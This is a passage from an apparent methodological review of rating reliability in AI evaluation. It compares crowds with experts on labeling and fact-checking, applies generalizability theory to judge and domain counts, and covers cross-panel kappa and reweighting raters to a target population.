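To avoid relying on opinion, Mao's study used later papers to assess astronomy questions that AI systems and simpler programs had generated from papers published up to a cutoff date. But someone still had to decide whether a later paper answered a question, made progress on it or only touched on the same topic. The two people who did this for 90 items agreed little (kappa 0.17). The leading AI models agreed with each other much more (0.60), but they agreed with the professional annotator only about as much as the two people agreed with each other. A researcher who checked only whether the models agreed would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were.

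The standard also has to be demanding enough. In a larger test, later papers studied 96% of the questions a language model wrote, but also 73% of those a program generated from random templates. Checking whether later papers answered the questions was more informative. They answered 39% of the questions from a method that started with patterns in the published evidence, compared with 15% of those from a language model alone.

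AI research ideas can also be judged against what a field goes on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of four research communities and found that the AI's choices fell well short of matching theirs. This comparison measures fashion as well as quality, since a community can overlook a good idea. Experts who reviewed a selection blind gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most of these were not good ideas that the communities had overlooked. But those ratings are also predictions, of the kind that Si and colleagues found unreliable.

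Experimental results come closest to an independent check, but they exist only for work that somebody does, and reviewers usually decide which work that is. A funder could correct for this by funding a small random sample of the proposals its panel rejected. For questions about the future, researchers can also record predictions now and check them later. Mao has published 200 astronomy questions, fixed in August 2026, whose answers will be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have had access to those papers, but people will still have to agree on what counts as an answer.

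## Fact-checking and simple labels: where crowds come close to experts

Many ratings concern things an ordinary reader can check, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On such tasks, the combined answers of a few untrained people can match an expert's at a fraction of the cost, and sometimes reveal the expert's mistakes.

### Five labeling tasks

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested crowds in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), when online task marketplaces were new. They had ten Mechanical Turk workers relabel each item in five language tasks that already had labels.

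| Task | Ten crowdworkers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | Correlation with experts 0.69 | One expert: 0.60 |
| Rate how similar two words are | Correlation with earlier ratings 0.952 | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agree on 91–96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure |
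| Choose the meaning of "president" in a passage | 99.4% correct | Best program: 98% |

On the headlines, a single crowdworker was clearly worse than a single expert (0.43 against 0.60), but the average of four crowdworkers was as good as one expert. The number needed varied by emotion, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten didn't quite match one expert. The comparison was fair because Snow and colleagues measured the crowd and the single expert against the same kind of standard, the average of five other experts.

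The crowd's majority answer differed from the answer key on only one of the 177 passages about presidents. In that passage, the key wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of ten crowdworkers rejected that answer.

The 21,690 labels cost less than $26 in total, so researchers could afford to have crowds label many more items than experts could have. However, Snow and colleagues had picked tasks that seemed natural and easy to learn, so their results show how well crowds do on suitable tasks without establishing how common such tasks are.

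### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose three raters each label 70% of items correctly and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right on 78.4% of items, compared with 70% for each rater alone.

Now suppose that one item in five contains a trap, such as a falsehood stated confidently. Each rater is right on 30% of the traps and 80% of the other items, which still averages 70%. The table shows how often the majority is right in each case.

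| Raters | Independent errors | One item in five is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

When the items include traps, accuracy stops improving at about 80% as the crowd grows, because a large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the traps wrong. A majority vote of 25 people gets 98% of the traps wrong.

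Researchers can look for shared errors by including items whose answers they know. If two raters with 70% accuracy make independent errors, both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items. In the example with traps, both are wrong on 13%. Items that are merely hard can also raise this figure, so it helps to check for items that most raters get wrong, since adding more raters won't correct those errors.

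### Lay readers and professional fact-checkers

False news is a harder test for crowds because its writers often set out to mislead. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's algorithms had selected, partly because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers read each article and could spend up to 30 minutes researching it. The 1,128 lay readers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. Both groups rated accuracy on the same seven scales.

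The fact-checkers agreed only moderately. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for 49% of articles, with a kappa of 0.38. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62 (0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest).

Allen and colleagues built politically balanced crowds by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each article's readers. When readers could see the publisher, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, not significantly below 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62. At the study's rates of pay, ten lay ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

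The comparison favors the crowd, though. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with each other one at a time. An average is easier to agree with, as in He and colleagues' study of LLM judges. (Allen and colleagues give correlations with single fact-checkers in a supplement.) If every pair of fact-checkers has a correlation of 0.62, the larger crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker should be about

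0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.57

By this estimate, 22 lay readers who did no research predicted a fact-checker's ratings only slightly less well than another fact-checker did.

More readers would add little, because the results had nearly stopped improving at 26. Noise in the fact-checkers' ratings also explains little of the gap. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three fact-checkers' ratings a reliability of 0.83, and correcting for this raises the crowd's correlation only to 0.66 / √0.83 = 0.72. The rest of the gap presumably comes mostly from errors that lay readers share, such as believing a plausible headline that half an hour of research would have refuted.

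Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than politically mixed crowds of the same size. The same was true of readers with above-average political knowledge. Choosing such readers roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, which saved money but did not improve the best achievable result.

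A crowd of 26 correctly classified articles as true or not true about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74% when they had not. These judgments may be accurate enough for showing doubtful articles to fewer people, which is the use Allen and colleagues recommend, but they would be a poor basis for publicly labeling a particular article false.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on news in real time and reached a less favorable conclusion. According to *New study: can ordinary users effectively fact check fake news*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), no simple way of combining ordinary users' answers was very accurate by the standard of professional fact-checkers. Machine learning helped but did not close the gap. One possible reason is that other outlets haven't yet confirmed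 or refuted a new story, so readers have less evidence to judge it by.

CSMaP also questions the classic example of crowd wisdom, in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox and their errors largely canceled out. *A modest ox* (2021) points out that false stories, unlike an ox, are designed to deceive. False news therefore contains more traps like those in the example above.

### Hate speech: knowledge or standpoint?

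Fact-checkers and lay readers at least agree that accuracy is the goal, whereas people dispute what counts as hate speech. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racism activists at labeling tweets for hate speech. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and programs trained on the activists' labels performed better.

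One explanation is that the activists knew more. Someone familiar with a community may recognize that its members use a slur among themselves as a joke, which an outsider may miss. Raters in widely used datasets have tended to label tweets in African American English as toxic, which suggests that many raters can make the same errors when they don't know a dialect.

The other explanation is a difference in standpoint. Activists may reserve the term "hate speech" for attacks on groups with little power, while crowdworkers may apply it to any vicious insult. Two people could both understand a tweet and still label it differently. Programs trained on the activists' labels performed better, but that doesn't settle the matter, because consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are right.

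The activists labeled fewer tweets as hate speech than the crowdworkers did, which suggests that knowledge explains at least part of the difference. If the activists had simply been more sensitive to offense, they should have labeled more. Researchers could test this directly by giving crowdworkers a note on the speaker, the context and any unfamiliar expressions. If the crowdworkers' labels then moved toward the activists', they had lacked knowledge. If any of the remaining gap closed once both groups used the same definition, that part would reflect a difference in standpoint.

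Researchers can sometimes supply missing knowledge in the instructions, but when standpoints differ, they must choose whose view the label should represent, however large the crowd is. Allen and colleagues, whose method worked in a country with two parties of similar size, raise a related concern that majorities elsewhere could certify falsehoods about minorities.

### When a label gets harder

A small change in the task can also determine whether a crowd is good enough. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had crowdworkers, students, an expert and a language model (Gemma 3) label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, raters chose what each sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one, they also marked the exact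 words that named what was being reviewed. Three crowdworkers and three students labeled each sentence, and Gemma 3 labeled it five times.

Donhauser and colleagues then trained or prompted four AI systems with each set of labels and scored the systems on 924 other sentences, which two experts had labeled. The scores below are averages over the four systems. Scores and agreement both use a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes missing and wrong labels.

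| Source of labels | Simpler task: agreement | Simpler task: system score | Harder task: agreement | Harder task: system score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 82.1 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63.4 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 62.5 |
| Expert | – | 82.7 | – | 65.1 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for the simpler task, but for the harder one the expert's labels were worth eight points more than the crowd's. Any German speaker can see that a reviewer liked the soup, but marking the right words requires knowing the project's conventions, such as whether a waiter's job title counts. The expert was a PhD student who had helped produce the original labels and now revised them, so part of the advantage was familiarity with these conventions.

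Two students misread the instructions in the same way, marking every topic that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. The agreement figures suggest that they worked on different batches, so the other two students in each batch could outvote the one who made the mistake. If both had worked on the same batch, their mistake would have become the majority label. The language model's near-perfect agreement with itself shows the same problem, since five runs of one model tend to repeat its errors.

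### When raters don't check

The clearest recent failure of a crowd came on a task that needed almost no special knowledge. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025), three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each of 400 examples by whether a statement was consistent with a source text. This task closely resembles the sentence task on which the 2008 crowd was about 90% correct. The workers' kappa was 0.07, and their majority vote was little better than random.

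On average, the crowdworkers called about 69% of the examples consistent. If three people gave that answer at random 69% of the time, they would all give it for 0.69³ = 33% of examples, close to the actual figure of 36%. Even among these unanimous cases, 37.9% of the statements were inconsistent under both the original and corrected labels.

Lack of effort was probably the main problem. Nahum and colleagues had already rejected almost half of the submitted work for faults such as copied or meaningless explanations. Some examples were also difficult, including sentence pairs that looked alike because a program had made them by swapping words. A selected and trained crowd might have done much better, since the study deliberately used ordinary crowdworkers with minimal screening, and those who labeled more examples did better.

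The study's main purpose was to find errors in existing labels, many of which came from trained annotators. A group of language models relabeled 640 examples from four datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed the examples where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, they were right over two-thirds of the time.

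After these corrections, GPT-4's score for telling consistent statements from inconsistent ones rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The researchers reviewed only disagreements, so any shared mistakes remained in the answer key. The review of the physics problems that GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed had the same limitation.

### The wording of the question

Two panels may also differ because researchers asked them different questions. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the raters the same and changed the question. Thirty-three graduate students rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5. On another occasion, they compared the same replies in pairs, choosing the better one and indicating how much better it was. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

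The students agreed with each other about as much in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. But a student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. The pairs on which students strongly disagreed also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same pairs.

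Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous under every format. However, no student answered the same question twice in the same format, so some of the change in labels between formats may be ordinary inconsistency. Replacing the students with language models changed the labels more than changing the format did, though the models were small (at most 8 billion parameters).

Changing the format doesn't always matter. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd ratings of political statements with professional fact-checkers' verdicts and found similar agreement on scales with 3, 6 and 100 levels, with one exception. Still, a study that compares a crowd's ratings with experts' choices can't attribute the whole difference to expertise, because the formats also differ.

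### When a crowd can replace experts

A crowd can replace experts if three conditions hold. First, raters must be able to check the answer and have enough time and incentive to do so. Nahum and colleagues' crowd had the source text and still failed. Second, errors must be mostly independent, which requires that raters work separately and that few items mislead many of them in the same way. Third, the necessary knowledge must be common or easy to look up. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of crowd fact-checking on the social network X, cites research in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts, perhaps partly because the science experts drew on specialist knowledge.

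AI outputs meet these conditions to different degrees:

| What raters judge | Can a crowd replace experts? |
|---|---|
| The topic or sentiment of an everyday text | Usually, with clear instructions and several raters per item |
| An address or date in a chatbot's reply | Yes, if raters have time to look it up |
| Whether a short summary matches its source | Only if raters are screened and hidden test items show that they read carefully |
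| Whether a news claim is true | For ranking many claims, but not for a verdict on one |
| Whether medical or legal advice is sound | Rarely, because lay raters share a trust in confident prose and don't know what is missing |
| Whether a reply is hateful | Only after researchers have decided whose standard applies |

A small pilot can show whether the conditions hold. Researchers could have experts label perhaps 100 items, give the same items to the crowd, and examine those that the crowd's majority got wrong. If these have something in common, such as a confident tone or a technical term, experts should handle items of that kind. The crowd's internal agreement can't replace this check, because two panels can each agree well internally and still disagree with each other, as happened with the panels that rated news summaries.

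The same expert labels can improve the crowd's vote on the remaining items. Snow and colleagues used them to estimate each worker's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly. In a simple version of their method, a worker with accuracy a gets a weight of

log(a / (1 − a))

With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better worker outvotes five of the weaker ones. A worker who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets a weight of zero. The full method raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task. But the formula assumes that workers make errors independently, so it can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

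## How far one panel's verdict carries to other judges and domains

A study that finds one AI system better than another has usually used only a few raters and a few domains, but its readers want to know whether the result would hold with other raters and in other domains. Exams pose a similar problem, since a student's mark depends partly on which questions came up and who graded the answers. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, was developed for such cases.

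### Splitting the error by its source

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes Cronbach's ideal score as the average a person would get over all the conditions a decision maker would accept, such as every suitable question and every qualified grader. A real score comes from a small sample of these conditions. Researchers first run a study to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, then use the estimates to predict how much error other designs would have.

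In one of Shavelson and Webb's examples, two interviewers each spoke to the same 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored every interview for anxiety.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between survivors | 1.84 |
| Interviewers differing about particular survivors | 1.82 |
| Raters differing about particular survivors | 0.27 |
| Leftover | 1.58 |

To get the reliability of a survivor's average score, divide each error variance by the number of interviewers, raters or scores it is averaged over:

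1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82/2 + 0.27/2 + 1.58/4) = 0.56

Using four raters instead of two would raise this to only 0.61, while using four interviewers would raise it to 0.70. Both changes double the number of scores, but adding interviewers helps more because they were the larger source of error.

The Spearman-Brown formula cannot make this distinction because it combines all error into one term. Brennan (1992), in an introduction also called *Generalizability Theory*, uses an invented writing test with three essay questions, two raters and a reliability of 0.74. If the number of questions doubles, Spearman-Brown predicts a reliability of 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82 because extra questions don't reduce the raters' disagreements over particular students.

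### Two domains or ten

In an AI evaluation, the systems take the place of the students. Suppose a company compares two systems in several domains. Each domain has its own raters and items, and every rater scores both systems' answers to every item in that domain. With n_d domains, n_r raters per domain and n_i items per domain, the error variance of the average difference between the systems is

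V_domain/n_d + V_rater/(n_d n_r) + V_item/(n_d n_i) + V_residual/(n_d n_r n_i)

The four variances describe how the difference between the systems changes:

- V_domain: from one domain to another
- V_rater: from one rater to another within a domain
- V_item: from one item to another within a domain
- V_residual: for any other reason, such as a rater's reaction to a particular item

A rater who is equally harsh on both systems adds no error, because the harshness cancels out.

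Suppose the variances are 0.04, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.30, and the company can afford 1,000 judgments, where a judgment is one rater's scores for both answers to one item. With two domains, five raters per domain and 100 items per domain, the error variance is

0.04/2 + 0.03/10 + 0.20/200 + 0.30/1,000 = 0.0243

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.156. With ten domains, two raters and 50 items, the error variance is

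0.04/10 + 0.03/20 + 0.20/500 + 0.30/1,000 = 0.0062

and the standard error is 0.079, about half as large for the same number of judgments. The table adds three other ways to divide 1,000 judgments. Its last column leaves out the domain term, for a company interested only in the domains it tested.

| Domains | Raters per domain | Items per domain | Standard error, including other domains | Standard error, tested domains only |
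|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.156 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 |

Adding raters can't make up for having too few domains, because the first term, V_domain/n_d, doesn't depend on the number of raters or items. With two domains that term is 0.02, so the standard error can't fall below √0.02, or 0.141, however many judgments are collected. Ten domains with one rater and ten items each would give a lower standard error, 0.110, with only 100 judgments.

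Within a domain, the best split of a fixed number of judgments makes the rater and item terms equal. Here that means about 6.7 times as many items as raters (0.20/0.03), which is close to the design with four raters and 25 items. But that design needs 40 experts instead of 20 and lowers the standard error only from 0.079 to 0.076, so it is probably not worth the extra recruitment. With one rater per domain, the company can't tell whether a system that does badly in law is weak in law or the lawyer disliked it.

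### Fixed and random domains

Domains are fixed if the conclusion concerns only the ones studied, and random if they stand for a larger population. Suppose system A leads by 0.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side:

| | Two domains | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Domains random | −0.11 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Domains fixed | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

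If the two domains are cardiology and contract law, the company can say that A is better on average across those two, but not across professional work in general, because the interval for that broader claim includes zero. The ten-domain study supports the broader claim if its domains represent professional work. A hospital that wants a system only for cardiology doesn't need the broader claim, so it should spend its whole evaluation budget on cardiology.

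Treating a factor as fixed or random changes what researchers can claim from the same data. In Brennan's writing test, the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 if the three essay questions are fixed, because a student's knack for those questions then counts as real ability instead of error. Researchers can also fix some factors and treat others as random. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven AI models grade essays from a Chinese exam. They fixed the two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, because every version of the exam would have both. They treated the particular stories, emails and raters as random.

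A study cannot hold every source of error fixed. Brennan points out that if it has only two and holds both fixed, its error is zero by definition, which he calls nonsensical. Researchers must also say which raters they would accept. In Brennan's example, one investigator wants the judgment of college instructors with a PhD in English, while another wants that of high school teachers. Results for the first group may be of little use to the second investigator, however reliable they are.

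An average over fixed domains can hide opposite results. A system that is 0.6 points ahead of another in cardiology and 0.2 behind in law leads by 0.2 on average. Shavelson and Webb describe a study that averaged teachers' behavior over reading and math lessons, although teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects. They recommend reporting both separate and combined results, so that readers can use whichever fits their decision.

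### Where the variances come from

Real variances have to be estimated from data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in use, to find which sources account for most of the variance. The breakdown of variance in HealthBench grades is this kind of analysis, and it attributed only 2.4% of the variance to physicians' general leniency.

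Suppose the company runs the ten-domain design and finds that A's average lead has a variance of 0.062 across the ten domains. Raters, items and the residual would produce 0.03/2 + 0.20/50 + 0.30/100 = 0.022 of this even if A's true lead were the same in every domain. The remaining 0.04 is the estimate of V_domain.

A company that only wants the standard error can skip the split and divide the variance of the ten leads by ten, which gives 0.0062, the same error variance as before. The common mistake is to treat all 1,000 judgments as independent. Their total variance is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.57, which would give a standard error of √(0.57/1,000), or 0.024. That is less than a third of the correct standard error for ten domains and less than a sixth of the correct standard error for two.

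Estimates of V_domain from a few domains are very imprecise. If the ten leads follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for V_domain runs from about 0.007 to 0.18. Two domains give almost no information about how much domains vary, so a company that had to estimate the error from two domain averages alone would need a 95% interval of 12.7 standard errors on each side instead of about two. Shavelson and Webb summarize simulations in which stable estimates required at least eight examples of whatever was varying, such as raters or tests.

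The same problem affects LLM judges. In Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, three models score learners' written requests. The estimated variance in the models' harshness is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Researchers with so few models or domains can use variance estimates from earlier studies, or limit their claims to the ones they tested.

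### How many raters and items?

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) estimated how many ratings are needed to compare two models reproducibly in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly resampled real ratings from datasets with many raters. Simulated model A answered as the raters did, and model B did the same but with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They then looked for the fewest ratings with which a statistical test could detect that A was better.

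In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, people rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The "majority label" rows compare each model's most common label with the raters' most common label, while the "spread of labels" rows compare how often the model and the raters gave each label.

| | Ratings needed, ignoring raters' habits | Ratings needed, accounting for them | Raters per item, accounting for them |
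|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, majority label | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety, spread of labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity, spread of labels | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |

Most raters judge many items, so a rater's habits affect all their ratings. Ignoring this made the toxicity data look up to five times as informative as they were. The totals are approximate, since Pandita and colleagues tried only nine budgets, from 100 to 50,000 ratings. Smaller differences are also harder to detect, and when they altered only 20% of model B's responses, even 50,000 safety ratings weren't enough to detect the difference using majority labels.

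Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five, and cite two 2026 companion papers that reached similar conclusions. One found that up to 1,000 ratings, with more than ten per item, could be enough to capture the full range of responses.

This advice fits studies of how opinion is distributed but may not fit comparisons of real systems. One thousand safety ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations, which was enough in the simulation partly because the random changes affected all conversations about equally. Real systems tend to fail on some items and do well on others, so V_item is larger and a study needs more items. The simulation also didn't vary the domain.

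Other work puts more weight on items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items. Across 20 datasets with three human ratings per item, judges that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking translation systems takes far more items, but telling ten similar systems apart is harder than deciding whether one judge is acceptable.

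Adding items eventually stops helping if there are too few judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, demonstrates this with LLM judges that scored answers from 0 to 5. If a single judge scores unlimited items, the reliability of the systems' scores approaches

V_system / (V_system + V_system×judge)

where V_system×judge measures how much judges differ over particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current ones. At the number of items each benchmark normally uses, the smallest difference that Anand's four sets of items could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. The median improvement that published papers reported was 0.28 points.

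Asking the judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, helped more than adding judges and raised the ceiling to 0.99. The judges also favored whichever system was shown first, by 8.6 percentage points, so researchers need to show each pair in both orders. Human judges may respond differently, but a company could try both formats in a pilot before paying for a larger panel.

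### Comparing two panels on the same items

Variance estimates predict how similar raters would judge. To find out whether a different kind of rater would agree, researchers can have a second panel rate the same items. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend Cohen's kappa to this case. They pair every rater in one panel with every rater in the other and calculate

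κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts and two crowdworkers label 20 answers as safe or unsafe, and each calls ten of them safe. The experts disagree on two answers, so their kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. The crowdworkers disagree on four, so theirs is 0.60. Pairing each expert with each crowdworker gives 4 × 20 = 80 comparisons. If the labels disagree in 28 of them, the kappa between the two groups is κₓ = 1 − 0.35/0.50 = 0.30.

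Some of that disagreement is noise within the panels. The correction resembles the one for news summaries and divides κₓ by the square root of the product of the panels' kappas:

0.30 / √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.43

A corrected value of 1 would mean that the panels differ no more than two samples of the same kind of rater would. Unlike a corrected correlation, this measure also works for categorical ratings and allows for missing ones.

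Wong and colleagues tested the method on data from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who made 4 million judgments of facial expressions in videos.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | κₓ | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

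Ratings of awe were noisy in both cities, but they were fairly similar between cities once the noise was removed. Raters agreed well on contentment within each city but not at all between cities. The videos, platform and instructions were the same, so the difference comes from the raters. They may have seen different emotions in the same faces or understood the word "contentment" differently.

A team with a small expert budget could ask trusted specialists to label a random sample of the crowd's items, with at least two specialists per item. If the corrected κₓ is close to 1, the crowd labels items much as the specialists would. Wong and colleagues also suggest comparing the kappa within the crowd to the kappa within the specialist panel. If the crowd's kappa is much higher, the workers may have colluded or the instructions may have oversimplified the task. The result applies only to the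 kinds of items that both panels rated.

### Reweighting ratings to a target population

When a panel's makeup differs from that of the people whose judgment matters, researchers can weight the ratings. In the invented profession from the discussion of who accepts rating work, 20% of the members were junior, but 60% of the people willing to rate were. Each group's weight is its share of the profession divided by its share of the panel, so juniors get 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 and seniors get 0.8/0.4 = 2. Juniors preferred chatbot A in 70% of comparisons and seniors in 45%, so the weighted result is

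0.6 × 0.33 × 70% + 0.4 × 2 × 45% = 50%

which matches the whole profession. If only half of the seniors who start the task finish it, each one who finishes counts double again.

Weighting makes results less precise because a few people's judgments count for much of the total. The usual measure of this loss is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 60 juniors and 40 seniors, this is 100² / 166.7 = 60, so the 100 raters give about as much precision as 60 drawn in the right proportions.

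Another approach is to predict how the missing people would have rated. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine prediction with weighting:

1. Train a model to predict ratings from the rater's traits, the content, and the rating an LLM gives when told to act as a person with those traits.
2. Average the model's predictions over the target population.
3. Calculate the model's errors on the real ratings, weight them toward the target population, and add their average to the result.

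Suppose the model correctly predicts 70% for juniors but predicts 55% for seniors, when the real figure is 45%. The average prediction for the profession is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55% = 58%. The model is 10 points too high for seniors, so the correction is 0.4 × 2 × (−10) = −8 points, and the final estimate is 50%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero in each group, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The method is called doubly robust because it gives a good estimate if either the predictions or the weights are good.

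Guerdan and colleagues tested it on three datasets in which they knew the true average for the target population. A 95% confidence interval should include the true value 95% of the time.

| | Invented data | Real chats, ratings from an LLM | Real chats, ratings from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Best earlier method for combining human and LLM ratings | 56% | 66% | 40% |
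| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The new method was much better than the others, but on the only dataset with ratings from people, its intervals were still too narrow. The mismatch between raters and the target population was also artificial, so the tests don't show how well the method handles self-selection among real experts.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same content in the same way, whether or not they belong to the panel. Suppose seniors who refuse to rate AI output would prefer chatbot A only 35% of the time, compared with 45% for those who agree. Only 5% of seniors agree, so the true figure for all seniors is 35.5%, and the figure for the profession is

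0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 35.5% = 42%

The method would still give 50% if researchers had recorded only seniority, because neither the predictions nor the weights would account for attitude to AI. Researchers should therefore record anything likely to affect both who joins and how they rate. They could also pay a few reluctant experts much more than the usual rate and check whether their ratings differ.

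Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the panel. If a panel has no cardiologists, researchers can only guess how cardiologists would have rated the output. The same goes for domains. Researchers can weight a study that is half law and half medicine so that law counts for 80% of the result, but they still can't learn anything about engineering from it.

### When nobody sampled at random

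Researchers almost never draw experts or domains at random. They hire whoever applies and test the domains they can find experts for. Jane Loevinger criticized psychological tests on similar grounds in 1965, arguing that test makers usually practice "expert selection rather than random sampling". Her more basic objection, which Shavelson and Webb quote, was that random sampling requires some way of listing the population, at least in principle, and nobody can list every possible test question.

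Shavelson and Webb use an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Researchers can treat items as randomly sampled if they could swap them for items they left out without expecting a different pattern of results. This makes the assumption of random sampling easier to satisfy, but it can still be false. A researcher might reasonably swap one office occupation in GDPval for another that passed the same digital-work test, but not for plumbing, which the selection rule excluded on purpose.

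The standard error for random domains is therefore best read as applying to domains like those in the study. For a wider population, it omits the effect of how the researchers chose the domains. If they chose subjects with clear answers because those are easy to grade, results could vary more across subjects with less clear answers and favor a different system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, settings and AI systems their findings cover, and what further evidence would extend them. The same statement would be useful in an annotation study.

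Researchers can also check how much the verdict depends on their choice of domains by recalculating the result with each domain left out in turn. If A's lead disappears without cardiology, the study is mainly evidence about cardiology. A stronger check is to choose a new domain, or preferably have a skeptic choose it, and predict the result before testing.

Loevinger's deeper objection has a practical answer for occupations, because government databases such as O\*NET list them. A team could define the population, perhaps as all occupations with mostly digital work, draw ten at random, and only then look for experts. It would fail to recruit experts for some of the ten, but if it published the full draw and the failures, readers could at least see which occupations were missing.
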